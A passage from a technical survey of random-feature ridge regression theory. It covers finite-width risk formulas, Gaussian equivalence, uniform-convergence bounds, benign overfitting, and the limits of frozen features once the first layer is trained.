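Defilippis and colleagues prove that the true risk differs from the formula by a relative error of order

n^(−1/2) + N^(−1/2),

up to logarithms, for kernels with regularly decaying eigenvalues and a penalty that isn't too small. The bound fails with probability at most n^(−c) + N^(−c), where one can choose any c at the price of a larger constant. The input dimension doesn't appear, and the number of eigenfunctions can be infinite. Because the error is relative, the formula remains accurate when the risk itself is tiny, which is why it could settle the minimal feature counts discussed earlier.

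The main assumption concerns quadratic forms. Let v be either of the vectors (ξₖψₖ(x))ₖ and (ξₖφₖ(w))ₖ, for a random input x or a random neuron w. For every positive semidefinite matrix A with Tr(ΣA) finite, the theorem requires

P(|vᵀAv − Tr(ΣA)| ≥ t ‖Σ^(1/2)AΣ^(1/2)‖_F) ≤ C exp(−t/C).

This is a sub-exponential tail, with the same constant C for every A. It holds by the Hanson–Wright inequality if the coordinates of v are independent and sub-Gaussian after scaling to variance one.

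Many non-linear features don't satisfy this condition. If A picks out a single eigenfunction ψ, the condition requires ψ² to be sub-exponential and hence ψ to be sub-Gaussian. For the quadratic polynomial (x₁² − 1)/√2 of a standard normal coordinate, the probability of exceeding t falls roughly like exp(−t/√2), too slowly to be sub-Gaussian. On a sphere every polynomial is bounded, but C would have to grow with d. Defilippis and colleagues call the assumption restrictive and leave spheres and hypercubes to future work. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, still rely on the assumption and note that an existing relaxation covers only kernel regression.

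The formula seems to be accurate well beyond the cases covered by the proof. Defilippis and colleagues tested it on 300 clothing images from FashionMNIST with sigmoid-shaped features, and on 500 synthetic samples with features designed to resemble those of a network after one training step. The simulated risks closely matched the predicted curves, including the peak, at several penalties. The results for spheres, which Hu and colleagues proved by a different method, are special cases of the formula.

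### A case with 1,000 equal eigenvalues

Suppose the kernel has 1,000 eigenvalues equal to 1, the target has |β| = 1 and there are n = 100 samples. This describes a linear target in 1,000 dimensions with the identity activation and standard normal inputs and weights. Always predicting zero gives an excess risk of 1.

Let λ go to zero with N > 100. Then D tends to n, so 1,000/(1 + ν₂) = 100 and ν₂ = 9 at every width. The ratio ν₁/ν₂ is 1 − n/N, and D₂ is 1,000/10² = 10. At N = 200, the ratio is 0.5 and

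- Υ = 2 × [0.25 + 0.25 × 10/190] = 0.526
- χ = 10/190 = 0.053
- bias = (81/0.474) × 1.053/100 = 1.8
- variance = τ² × 0.526/0.474 = 1.11 τ².

The table gives the results for other widths. The variance factor multiplies τ², and the last column is the lowest bias that any penalty achieves.

| N | Bias, λ → 0 | Variance factor, λ → 0 | Bias at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.9 | 1.00 | 0.996 |
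| 100 | diverges | diverges | 0.992 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 1.11 | 0.984 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.950 |
| ∞ | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.900 |

The bias is higher than at infinite width by 0.1 when N = 1,000 and by 0.9 when N = 200, which equals 0.9 n/(N − n) in both cases. The variance factor is higher by n/(N − n).

The same pattern holds for any kernel with more than n positive eigenvalues. Substituting D = n into the formula and simplifying gives, for N > n and λ → 0,

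R(n, N) = R(n, ∞) + (n/(N − n)) [R(∞, n) + τ²].

The bracket contains everything that n neurons can't fit even with unlimited data: the label noise and the part of the target they miss. For N < n, the result is

R(n, N) = R(∞, N) + (N/(n − N)) [R(∞, N) + τ²].

The first of these formulas also explains the coefficient 0.145 for linear targets with n = 3d, which is the best error that 3d ReLU neurons can achieve.

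For N much larger than n, n/(N − n) is close to n/N, the 1/N rate of the earlier expansion. Closer to the peak, this approximation underestimates the gap in the bias. In the example, it gives 0.09 at N = 1,000, where the formula gives 0.10, and 0.45 at N = 200, where the formula gives 0.90. The gap falls to a tenth of the bracket when N = 11n.

The limit λ → 0 lies outside the theorem's stated range, because its error bound contains high powers of quantities that can grow like 1/λ. For this example, though, a direct calculation is possible. With Gaussian inputs and weights and no label noise, the average excess risk for N > 101 is exactly

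0.9 + 90/(N − 101).

This is 1.809 at N = 200, compared with 1.8 from the formula, and the two agree to four digits at N = 1,000.

A positive penalty keeps the risk finite at N = n. At N = n = 100, the formula gives a bias of 14 for λ = 1 and about 135 for λ = 0.01. The best penalty lowers the bias to 0.992, slightly below the bias from predicting zero. This removes the peak but can't compensate for having few neurons. Even with the best penalty, the bias at N = 200 is 0.084 above the kernel limit.

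The gap can again be negative when noise dominates and λ is tiny. If the labels are pure noise, the excess risk in this example is 0.05 τ² with five neurons and 0.11 τ² in the kernel limit. Hu and colleagues find that the best width in such cases can be well below n.

### Gaussian equivalence

Many of these exact results use Gaussian equivalence, which makes the calculations much easier. With the neurons held fixed, it replaces the features σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩) with Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances. In the proportional limit, for example, a neuron's output behaves like a constant plus a multiple of ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ plus independent Gaussian noise in place of the higher-degree part of the activation. Gaussian equivalence also replaces the target, preserving its covariance with each feature.

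The central limit theorem is one reason to expect a Gaussian version of the random-feature model to have the same risk. A prediction is a weighted sum of many features, so if no small group of them dominates, its distribution over inputs is close to Gaussian. Mei and Montanari found that ridge regression has the same limiting risk in both models, and later work extended this to many other losses in the proportional limit. Hu and colleagues proved the equivalence for ridge regression when the width N and sample size n scale as powers of the input dimension d.

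Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* that the extension to other losses fails when N and n are of order d², the target depends on a few fixed directions of the input, and either the training loss or the test loss is not quadratic.

They illustrate the reason with regression on all quadratic polynomials of d standard normal inputs. The fitted predictor is α times the target plus a remainder that is spread over many directions and is approximately Gaussian at a new input. If the target is also a quadratic polynomial spread over many directions, the whole prediction is approximately Gaussian, and the equivalence holds. If the target is instead (G² − 1)/√2, where G = ⟨u, x⟩ for a fixed unit vector u, the prediction contains α(G² − 1)/√2, which stays skewed however large d is. This term is positive with probability 32%, whereas a mean-zero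 Gaussian variable is positive with probability 50%.

The average squared error depends only on means and covariances, so this skewness doesn't affect it. The skewness does affect other measures of error, such as how often the prediction has the wrong sign. When the remainder has the same mean square as the α-part, the Gaussian model gives a sign-error rate of 25%, but the correct rate is about 29%.

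This problem doesn't arise in the proportional limit, because the network learns only the linear part of the target, and a linear function of Gaussian inputs is Gaussian. When N and n are of order d², the network also starts to learn the quadratic part.

In simulations with d = 50, 1,250 samples and ReLU features, Wen and colleagues compared two targets with the same amounts of degree-two and degree-three components, so that both have the same Gaussian model. One target depends on a single direction, and the other has random coefficients. They trained with the squared loss or the hinge loss, a common loss for classification, and tested with the squared error or the share of wrong signs. The Gaussian prediction was correct for the random target in all four combinations, but for the single-direction target only when they trained with the squared loss and tested with the squared error.

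Their repair treats the important direction separately. For a target that depends on ⟨u, x⟩, the new model keeps that variable as it is and represents neuron i by

μ₁⟨wᵢ, u⟩⟨u, x⟩ + μ₂⟨wᵢ, u⟩² (⟨u, x⟩² − 1)/√2 + Gaussian remainder,

where μ₁ and μ₂ measure the linear and quadratic parts of the activation. The remainder is independent of ⟨u, x⟩ and has the covariance of the features after removal of the direction u. Only one non-Gaussian variable, the square of ⟨u, x⟩, has to be added, so exact calculations are still possible. Wen and colleagues prove that this conditional Gaussian model gives the correct training and test errors for N and n of order d² and a broad class of losses. If the target has no such special direction, the model reduces to the ordinary Gaussian one.

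The failure doesn't affect the formulas in this section, which use a ridge fit and squared error. It would matter for a classifier on the same features.

### Data augmentation and labels from a weaker model

Two 2026 papers extend deterministic equivalents to training data that aren't independent, noisy samples of the target. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) studies data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples, such as images with some pixels masked. The copies depend on the originals, so the standard formulas don't apply.

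In the simplest case, where the alterations preserve the labels and leave the features unchanged on average, augmentation acts as an extra penalty that is largest in the directions where the alterations change the features most. Augmentation therefore helps if it mainly varies the features in directions that carry little information about the target, and hurts if it varies them in informative directions.

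The error bound is of order κ^(−9/2) n^(−1/2), where κ is the penalty in a loss averaged over samples. At κ = 0.01 this is 10⁹/√n, which is too large to be informative at any realistic sample size. The formula was nevertheless accurate in simulations with κ of 0.01 or more. Morisset and colleagues also used it to predict the error in reconstructing a missing 5 × 5 pixel patch at the centre of handwritten digits. The predictions were nearly exact for a linear model on the raw pixels but less accurate near the peak with a non-linear feature map. In most of their experiments, augmentation reduced the variance and hardly changed the bias.

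Wu and colleagues analyse a student network trained only on labels from a teacher. Both are random-feature networks with their own width, sample size and penalty, and the student sees fresh inputs but no true labels. The formula predicts the student's error with respect to the original target. For power-law eigenvalues and coefficients, it also gives the rate at which this error falls:

- If the teacher has the optimal width and penalty, the student can't achieve a faster rate.
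- If label noise dominates the teacher's error and its settings aren't optimal, a student with a suitable width and penalty always achieves a faster rate.
- If bias dominates the teacher's error, a faster rate is possible only in some cases.

The student can reach the optimal rate even when the teacher's error doesn't fall as the sample size grows. For example, a very wide teacher with a tiny penalty fits label noise no matter how many samples it has, but the student's larger penalty can filter out much of that noise.

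## Whether a small finite-width gap implies good generalisation

A network's risk equals the risk of its kernel limit plus the finite-width gap. If the kernel limit predicts badly on a task, a small gap shows only that the wide network predicts badly too.

For example, suppose the network has ordinary ReLU neurons without biases, the inputs lie on the sphere with d = 100, and the target is a multiple of x₁x₂x₃ with mean square 1. Because these neurons have no cubic part, every function the network or its kernel limit can produce is uncorrelated with the target. Any such function f̂ has excess risk 1 + E[f̂(x)²], which is lowest, at 1, when f̂ is zero. With 1,000 noiseless samples and λ close to zero, the formula of Defilippis and colleagues gives an excess risk of 1.27 for the kernel limit and 1.28 for a network with 101,000 neurons. The gap is only 0.01, but both predictors do worse than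 predicting zero.

Shifting the ReLU restores the cubic part, but 1,000 samples are still far too few to fit it. Misiakiewicz and Montanari add that no other kernel depending only on the inner product of the inputs would do better.

A bound on the gap gives a guarantee for the network only when combined with a separate bound for the kernel limit on the same sample. Wiederhold and colleagues cite one by Arora and others (2019), which is of order n^(−1/2). If the gap is of order √(n/N), as in Wang and Zhu's bound, it falls to the same order once N is about n². For 1,000 samples, this means about a million neurons, up to constants.

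### Uniform convergence and noisy labels

The other way to bound a network's risk R(f) is to measure its training error R̂(f) and bound the train-test gap, R(f) − R̂(f). Uniform convergence bounds the largest value of this gap over a class of networks that is sure to contain the fitted one. For random features, the class is usually a norm ball, the set of all networks whose squared output weights sum to less than some limit.

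A small train-test gap does not show that a network predicts well, since a network that always outputs zero has almost no gap. A good predictor can also have a substantial gap. If a network fits noisy labels exactly, its training error is zero, so the gap equals the population risk. That risk is at least the label-noise variance τ², so a useful bound on the gap can't be below τ² and shouldn't be far above it.

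*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) shows that norm balls can fail this test badly, using a linear regression whose inputs have a few signal coordinates and a huge number of "junk" coordinates. Apart from noise, the labels depend only on the signal. The junk coordinates have tiny variances that sum to λ. The interpolator with the smallest weight norm uses these coordinates to fit the label noise. At new inputs the junk part contributes almost nothing, so the model predicts like ridge regression on the signal with penalty λ. Its excess risk vanishes as the sample size n grows, provided λ grows more slowly than n.

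Storing the noise takes weights of squared length about τ²n/λ, so the norm ball has to be at least this large. But the ball then also contains predictors that spend all of that length on the direction in which the sample covariance is least accurate. If λ is large, the covariance error is of order √(λ/n), so these predictors have a train-test gap of order

(τ²n/λ) × √(λ/n) = τ²√(n/λ).

The bound tends to infinity while the actual excess risk tends to zero.

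Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, show that a two-sided bound can be too weak to be useful even when the class is restricted to the predictors that the training method typically produces. In their examples, gradient descent finds classifiers with test error below a small ε, but no two-sided bound over this class can guarantee that |R − R̂| is less than 1 − ε.

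Zhou and colleagues prove a similar result for the junk-feature regression. Reversing the sign of every junk coordinate in a training sample gives an equally likely sample, so the interpolator fitted to the reversed sample belongs to the class, and its population risk is close to τ². On the original sample, the junk coordinates contribute the noise with the opposite sign, so this interpolator misses each label by about twice the noise and its training error is about 4τ². Any two-sided bound must therefore be at least 3τ².

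This predictor has a high training error but a low population risk, so the gap between them is harmless. Zhou and colleagues point out that the argument doesn't rule out one-sided bounds, although existing proofs essentially bound both sides. The negative results in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. For interpolators with the smallest weights, *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) describes a sense in which any bound of a commonly proved type must sometimes be very loose.

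### Three quantities compared in the random-feature model

Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, calculated how loose these bounds are for random features. Their inputs and weight vectors are uniform on spheres, the target is linear, and N, n and d grow in proportion with N > n. They measure the size of a network by A = Σᵢ aᵢ²/d in the present scaling, and compare

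- R, the population risk of the interpolator with the smallest output weights
- U, the largest value of R(f) − R̂(f) over a norm ball
- T, the largest population risk of any interpolator in the same ball.

The ball must contain the smallest interpolator, so its limit on A is 1.5 times that interpolator's value of A. By construction, U ≥ T ≥ R. The table shows how the quantities scale with n/d for very wide networks and large samples. In the last column, τ² is subtracted from U, T and R.

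| Quantity | No label noise | With label noise |
|---|---|---|
| A of the smallest interpolator | constant | n/d |
| U, norm ball | (n/d)^(−1/2) | (n/d)^(1/2) |
| T, interpolators in the ball | (n/d)^(−1) | constant |
| R, actual risk | (n/d)^(−2) | (n/d)^(−1) |

Without noise, all three quantities fall to zero, so both bounds are informative, but they greatly overestimate the number of samples needed for a given accuracy. With noise, U grows with the sample size and becomes useless, while T stays within a constant of the actual risk. Yang and colleagues obtained these exponents by fitting straight lines to their exact formulas on a logarithmic scale.

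A rough calculation for the ReLU in the kernel limit explains most of the table. The linear part contributes ¼ to a neuron's mean square output, and the higher-degree parts together contribute γ = 0.091, which acts as a built-in ridge penalty.

1. Fitting a linear target of mean square 1 takes A = 4. Storing the noise takes a further τ²(n/d)/γ, or about 11τ²n/d, which is why A grows with n.
2. A linear function that uses the whole ball has mean square 1.5A/4. In the worst direction, the sample underestimates this mean square by a fraction of about 2√(d/n). U is therefore of order A/√(n/d), a relation that Yang and colleagues also found numerically.
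3. To have a higher risk than the smallest interpolator, another interpolator must add a function that is zero at every training input. The cheapest is a linear function ⟨β, x⟩ with narrow spikes that cancel it at those inputs, and it costs about |β|²(n/d)/γ. The ball leaves A/2 to spend, which buys an additional risk of about τ²/2 with noise and 0.18 d/n without.

For example, at n = 100d and τ² = 0.1, the actual excess risk is about 0.001. T exceeds τ² by about 0.06, and U is at least 8, whereas predicting zero has a population risk of 1.1. Without noise, the actual risk is about 0.00001, T is about 0.002 and U is about 0.3.

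Yang and colleagues also varied the width, keeping n = 1.5d and τ² = 0.1. U, T, R and A all approach their infinite-width values at the rate 1/N, so both bounds correctly predict that wider networks have lower risk. This does not show that either bound is small. With enough noisy samples, U exceeds the error of predicting zero at every width, even though it has the right dependence on N.

To check the formulas for U and T, Yang and colleagues simulated networks with N = 500, n = 300 and d = 200 for a range of ball sizes. The averages over 20 draws lie close to the predicted curves. These simulations had no label noise, so the evidence that U fails with noisy labels comes from the formulas. The theorem behind the formulas assumes two technical properties of random matrices, which they expect to hold but don't prove.

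### When fitting noise is harmless

A model shows benign overfitting if it fits noisy labels exactly and its excess risk still tends to zero as n grows. On a sphere, random-feature networks can do this with the narrow spikes described earlier, which barely affect predictions at new inputs.

For a general kernel, Misiakiewicz and Montanari bound the part of the excess risk due to noise by a constant times

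τ² (k⋆/n + n/r),

under mild conditions on the eigenvalues. Here k⋆ is the number of eigenvalues above the effective penalty, and r measures how many directions share the rest of the spectrum:

r = (Σ_{k>k⋆} ξₖ²)² / Σ_{k>k⋆} ξₖ⁴.

Overfitting is benign if, compared with n, there are few strong directions, so that the noise in them averages out, and many weak directions, so that the stored noise is spread thinly across them. The kernel in the opening example, with d = 100 and n = 1,000, has about 100 strong directions and an r of about 6,600. The ratio of strong directions to n is therefore about 0.10, and n/r is about 0.15. Their sum, 0.25, is close to the 0.27 by which the risk exceeded 1 in that example, where the cubic target acted as noise of variance 1.

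Many kernels in a fixed dimension don't have enough weak directions. If the eigenvalues are k^(−α), both k⋆ and r are of order n. As λ goes to zero, the formula for the kernel limit gives an excess risk from noise of (α − 1)τ² for large n. With α = 2, fitting the noise makes the population risk twice that of the best possible predictor, however large the sample. Eigenvalues proportional to 1/(k (ln k)^β) with β > 1 barely satisfy the condition, because the two ratios shrink only like 1/ln n, which is still 0.07 at a million samples.

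*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) introduced the name "tempered" for the intermediate case, in which the excess risk converges to a positive constant. In the catastrophic case it grows without bound. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) gives a criterion based on the sum of all eigenvalues after the k-th, divided by the largest of them. Call this effective rank r_k. As k grows, overfitting is

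- benign if k/r_k tends to zero
- tempered if k/r_k tends to a positive constant
- catastrophic if k/r_k tends to infinity.

For eigenvalues k^(−α), the limit is α − 1, so overfitting is tempered. For exponentially decaying eigenvalues, r_k stays bounded and overfitting is catastrophic. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* shows that, under natural assumptions, overfitting is catastrophic for the Gaussian kernel but tempered for the Laplace kernel, whose eigenvalues decay more slowly. Its experiments suggest that overfitting is also tempered for many standard deep networks trained to fit their labels exactly.

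A finite network also needs enough neurons to generalise well. With N > n and λ close to zero, the exact formula gives an excess risk at least τ²n/(N − n) above that of the kernel limit. At N = 2n, this term equals the noise variance, even if the kernel limit overfits benignly. A bound on the finite-width gap is useful here because it shows how wide the network must be to tolerate noise as well as the kernel limit does.

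### The case for norm-based bounds

The exact formulas require the kernel's eigenvalues, the target's coefficients and the noise variance, which are usually unknown. They also describe only the ridge fit. A norm-based bound requires the training error, the size of the fitted weights and some control on the size of the features and labels. It covers every network in the class, so it applies to any fitted solution, including one found by an unfamiliar algorithm or by stopping training early. This generality is part of why the bound is loose, since U and T are worst cases over the whole class and R is the risk of one network in it.

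The negative results also depend on which class one chooses. Zhou and colleagues show that in the junk-feature model, a low norm and zero training error are together enough for good predictions, but neither is enough alone. Their bound for interpolators in a norm ball proves that the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator vanishes. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extends this approach to linear regression with any Gaussian inputs. Its bound covers the interpolators in an arbitrary class and depends on the class's Gaussian width, which measures how far the class extends in a random direction on average. The paper applies the bound to norm balls and to interpolators that minimise the sum of the absolute weights. Random features are not Gaussian, so the result doesn't automatically apply to them.

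The norm of the output weights can also describe a network better than its width does. For Gaussian features with N > n and λ close to zero, the expected squared norm is about N/(N − n) = 1 + n/(N − n) times its kernel value. The excess risk exceeds the kernel's by a constant times n/(N − n), so the risk is a linear function of the squared norm. In the earlier example with 1,000 equal eigenvalues, 100 samples and no noise, the risk is nine times the squared norm at every width above 100. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, also find in theory and simulations that risk rises nearly linearly with the norm for overparametrised networks with a weak penalty, and they see no double descent when they plot risk against norm.

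However, the norm alone doesn't determine the risk. The slope of nine depends on the eigenvalues and the target, so one can't calculate it from the weights alone. Networks with fewer neurons than samples also follow a different curve. In the same example, networks with 66 and 400 neurons both have a squared norm of about 0.13, but their excess risks are 2.7 and 1.2. Wang and colleagues find that at equal norm the overparametrised network consistently has the lower risk. They don't claim that this norm is the best measure of capacity.

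Wang and Lin (2024) note in *Nonasymptotic Theory for Two-Layer Neural Networks* that, when the first layer is trained, common norm measures can grow with the network and fail to track its test error. Bounds based on these measures are then vacuous for large networks. Wang and Lin avoid this by adding a norm penalty during training, and their bound holds at every width and for every global minimiser of the penalised error.

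### A checklist for reading a published bound

1. Find out whether the bound compares two widths or compares training with test error. Papers use "generalisation" for both. A result about how width changes the training error doesn't carry over to the test error, which also involves mixed train-test covariances.

2. List what is random and what the theorem holds fixed. An average over neurons for a fixed training sample, such as Kim's, predicts neither the error of a single network nor the effect of collecting new data. Check whether the bound holds for all inputs or only for inputs chosen in advance, and whether it allows fitted output weights to depend on the neurons.

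3. Look for d, n and 1/λ inside the constants. If the constant grows like √n, an error of order N^(−1/2) is really of order √(n/N). High powers of 1/λ make a bound useless for weak penalties, and the target's norm can hide a dependence on d.

4. Insert realistic numbers and compare the result with the error of predicting zero. For a bound on the population risk, that error is E[f⋆(x)²] + τ², and for a bound on the excess risk it is E[f⋆(x)²]. A bound above this level is uninformative, even if it falls at the right rate. If the constants are unspecified, the bound can show how the error scales but not whether it is small.

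5. For a bound on the finite-width gap, find the risk of the kernel limit as well. A gap of 0.01 hardly matters if the kernel's excess risk is 0.5, but if the kernel's excess risk is 0.001, the network's can be eleven times as large.

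## What the bounds leave out once the first layer is trained

All the bounds so far assume that the first layer keeps its random weights, but in practice people usually train every layer. The bounds still describe the network if training hardly moves the first layer. When training moves it substantially, the network can learn targets that neither a random-feature network of realistic width nor its kernel limit can fit.

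### When frozen features describe training

In gradient descent, a neuron's first-layer weights change in proportion to its output weight, so with small output weights and a short training run, the first layer stays almost where it started. Yehudai and Shamir use this to prove a guarantee for stochastic gradient descent on both layers, with the hinge loss, inputs of length at most one and an activation with slope at most one. They compare the trained network with all random-feature networks that use the initial neurons and satisfy Σᵢ aᵢ² ≤ C², where C ≥ 1. If N ≥ 64C⁶/ε⁴, then within 4C²/ε² steps the trained network reaches an expected loss at most ε above that of the best random-feature network in this class.

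For C = 1 and ε = 0.1, this means 640,000 neurons and 400 steps. The steps are so small that each weight vector, typically about 0.6 long, moves by less than 10⁻⁸ in total. The guarantee is that training does at least about as well as frozen features.

Small movements can still matter when many neurons make them together. If wᵢ moves by vᵢ, the network's output changes to first order by

N^(−1/2) Σᵢ aᵢ σ′(⟨wᵢ, x⟩) ⟨vᵢ, x⟩.

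This is linear in the movements, so training the first layer amounts to linear regression on Nd features determined by the initial weights. Theorists call this model the linearised network and its infinite-width kernel the neural tangent kernel. For ReLU neurons, σ′ is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so the approximation holds if few neurons switch on or off at the training inputs.

Whether a network is in this regime depends on its output scaling as well as its width. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer ReLU networks with 512 inputs, 5,120 neurons and 5,120 samples on a target made of two ReLU neurons. With one output scaling, the neurons stayed close to their starting points. With an extra factor of N^(−1/2) in front of the output, they moved far from their starting points and aligned with the target's two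 directions. Both networks reached a training loss below 0.001, so we can't tell which regime a network is in from how well it fits the training data.

### Frozen, linearised and trained networks on quadratic targets

*Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) compares the three kinds of network on quadratic targets, with Gaussian inputs and the activation σ(t) = t². It proves that the gaps between their risks can be unbounded when there are fewer neurons than input dimensions. With more neurons than dimensions, both the linearised and the fully trained network reach zero risk.

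The target x₁x₂ at d = 100 shows why. Suppose data are unlimited and the network can also add a constant.

- A frozen network combines N fixed squares ⟨wᵢ, x⟩². By the earlier count of quadratic harmonics, it captures at most N/5,049 of the target on average.
- A linearised network can produce Σᵢ ⟨wᵢ, x⟩⟨vᵢ, x⟩ for any choice of the vᵢ. It misses only the part of the target in which both factors are orthogonal to every wᵢ, a share of about (1 − N/d)².
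- A trained network needs two neurons, because x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

| N | Frozen: share missed | Linearised: share missed | Trained: share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 99.9% | 96% | 0 |
| 50 | at least 99% | 25% | 0 |
| 100 | at least 98% | 0 | 0 |
| 5,050 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the error for the best first-layer weights. Whether gradient descent finds them is a separate question.

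The advantage of training the first layer also depends on the target. If 50 of the coordinates enter as +xⱼ² and the other 50 as −xⱼ², a trained network with 50 neurons can match only half of them and misses 50% of the target. The linearised network misses about 25%, because it has 5,000 adjustable numbers and the target has no small set of important directions for the trained network to find.

### A single ReLU neuron

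Yehudai and Shamir prove a much stronger lower bound for frozen features. The inputs are standard Gaussian and the target is one ReLU neuron, max(⟨w⋆, x⟩ + b⋆, 0), with |w⋆| = d³ and |b⋆| ≤ 6d⁴ + 1. The features can be any functions of Wx, where W has random rows on the unit sphere, provided their norms are not exponentially large. This includes deep networks whose first layer is random. For some b⋆ and every direction of w⋆, with high probability over W, a squared error of at most 1/50 requires

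N maxᵢ |uᵢ| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴),

where the uᵢ are the coefficients of the features and c is a universal constant. Either the width or the largest coefficient must therefore be exponential in d. Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that the condition on the coefficients is unnecessary.

The proof uses a triangular wave ψ that rises and falls with slope one. For a random w of length d, the function ψ(⟨w, x⟩) oscillates many times over the typical range of inputs. Two such waves in different directions are almost uncorrelated, and in high dimensions there are exponentially many directions. A fixed function can't correlate noticeably with more than a few of these waves, so its average squared correlation with a random one is exponentially small. This applies to each random feature, so a combination of features with moderate coefficients stays nearly uncorrelated with the wave and leaves almost all of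 the wave's mean square, which is at least 1/6, as error.

The last step extends the result from waves to single neurons. The wave is a sum of about 6d² ReLU neurons with the same w and different biases. If the features could approximate each of these neurons accurately, they could also approximate the wave by adding up the approximations. They can't, so at least one bias gives a neuron that the features can't approximate. Because the distribution of W has no preferred direction, the same bias gives such a neuron for every direction of w⋆.

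The large weights in the theorem make it a result about very accurate approximation. Scaling a ReLU neuron's weights and bias only scales its output, so the same result for |w⋆| = 1 concerns a squared error of 1/(50d⁶), which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at d = 100. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a rough approximation takes exponentially many features.

For a fixed accuracy, the number of frozen neurons needed grows as a power of d. For the target max(⟨w⋆, x⟩ − ½, 0) with |w⋆| = 1, the high-dimensional limit predicts that a network with between d² and d³ frozen neurons leaves about 8% of the variance unexplained. One trained neuron can represent the target exactly, and earlier work had shown that gradient methods can learn a single ReLU neuron on Gaussian inputs, at least without a bias.

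A second version allows any features whose distribution doesn't depend on the target, but proves hardness only for some w⋆. It covers the linearised network and kernel predictors, whose features are the functions K(xⱼ, ·). Widening the frozen network until it matches its kernel limit therefore doesn't avoid the hardness.

### One gradient step

Ba and colleagues study a single gradient step on the first layer, with Gaussian inputs and with N, n and d growing in proportion. The target g(⟨β, x⟩) depends on the input only along one direction β and has a linear part. After the step, they freeze the first layer again and fit the output weights by ridge regression on a fresh sample.

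The step changes each neuron to approximately

wᵢ + η μ aᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ,

where η is the step size and μ is the linear coefficient of the activation. The average of yⱼxⱼ estimates the linear part of the target, which points along β. All the neurons therefore move along nearly the same line, each in proportion to its own output weight. The initial output weights are of order N^(−1/2), so η must be of order √N to move a neuron by an amount comparable with its own length.

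For odd activations, Ba and colleagues prove that Gaussian equivalence still holds after a first-layer training step with η of order one. The step lowers the risk of the ridge fit for any fixed ratios of N, n and d, but never below that of the best linear predictor. The improvement vanishes as N/d grows.

With η of order √N, a neuron that has moved a distance c along β computes about σ(c⟨β, x⟩ + z), where z comes from its random starting weights. Averaging many neurons with similar c removes z, at the same 1/N rate as for formula weights. What remains is a non-linear function of ⟨β, x⟩ alone. Let e⋆ be the smallest mean squared difference between this function and g over all c. For a bounded activation, a suitable penalty and n/d above some constant, the risk is at most

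10e⋆ + C(√(e⋆d/n) + d/n).

When both σ and g are the error function erf, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, c = √3 makes the match exact, and the risk is then of order d/n. In the same limit, a wide range of fixed kernels can't beat the best linear predictor, which has an excess risk of 0.040. These include the initial network's own kernel, its neural tangent kernel and smooth kernels of the inner product or distance. Simulations with 512 inputs confirmed that the large step reduces the risk below that of the best linear predictor.

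The target in this example is already 91% linear, so the step recovers a small remainder. The proof covers only pairs of σ and g with a small e⋆, and Ba and colleagues expect most targets to need more than one step. Fresh data for the ridge fit also matters, because otherwise the features would depend on the sample that determines the output weights.

### Why random sampling fails for a sparse penalty

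Another way to adapt the features is to start from all possible neurons and use a penalty that selects a few. Celentano and colleagues use output weights cᵢ in the 1/N scaling and choose the interpolator with the smallest Σᵢ |cᵢ|^p. The case p = 2 leads to the kernel limit, and p = 1 corresponds to the Barron norm.

Suppose the target is a single neuron w⋆. The infinite-width network can approximate it by putting all the weight on a small region around w⋆. If a random neuron falls in this region with probability q, the coefficient there must be 1/q. As the region shrinks, the average of |c| stays at 1, but the average of c² is 1/q and grows without bound. A p = 2 penalty therefore rules out this solution, which a p = 1 penalty favours.

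A random sample of neurons is unlikely to contain one in the right region. At d = 100, about one random direction in 20 million lies within 60 degrees of a given direction.

For 1 < p ≤ 2, Celentano and colleagues prove that polynomially many neurons are enough for the finite network to approach the infinite-width interpolator, under technical conditions on the features and for typical labels. The number of neurons N must be much larger than both (n ln n)² and (n ln n)^((Q+1)/2) for their proof to apply, where Q = p/(p − 1). The larger exponent is 2 for p between 1.5 and 2, but rises to 3 at p = 1.25 and to 6 at p = 1.1. These widths are sufficient but not always necessary, since about n ln n neurons are enough for p = 2.

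The proof replaces the choice of N output weights by an equivalent problem with one unknown uⱼ per sample:

maximise ⟨u, y⟩ − (1/N) Σᵢ |⟨φᵢ, u⟩|^Q/Q,

where φᵢ is the vector of neuron i's outputs at the training inputs. The sum is an average over independent neurons, and the number of unknowns stays at n as the network widens, so concentration inequalities apply again. As p approaches 1, Q tends to infinity and the rare neurons with the largest |⟨φᵢ, u⟩| dominate the average. At p = 1, the average turns into the constraint that |⟨φ(w), u⟩| ≤ 1 for every possible neuron w. Checking this at randomly chosen neurons can miss the ones that violate it.

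Better sampling can't remove the difficulty in general. For the activation min(max(t, 0), 1), Celentano and colleagues prove that computing the smallest p = 1 penalty to within n^(−C), for some constant C, is NP-hard under randomised reductions. They start from the known hard problem of deciding whether some half-space correctly classifies nearly all of a set of labelled points or none does much better than chance. If the set of allowed weight vectors is closed and bounded, the infinite-width problem has a solution with at most n + 1 neurons, so the difficulty is in finding them.

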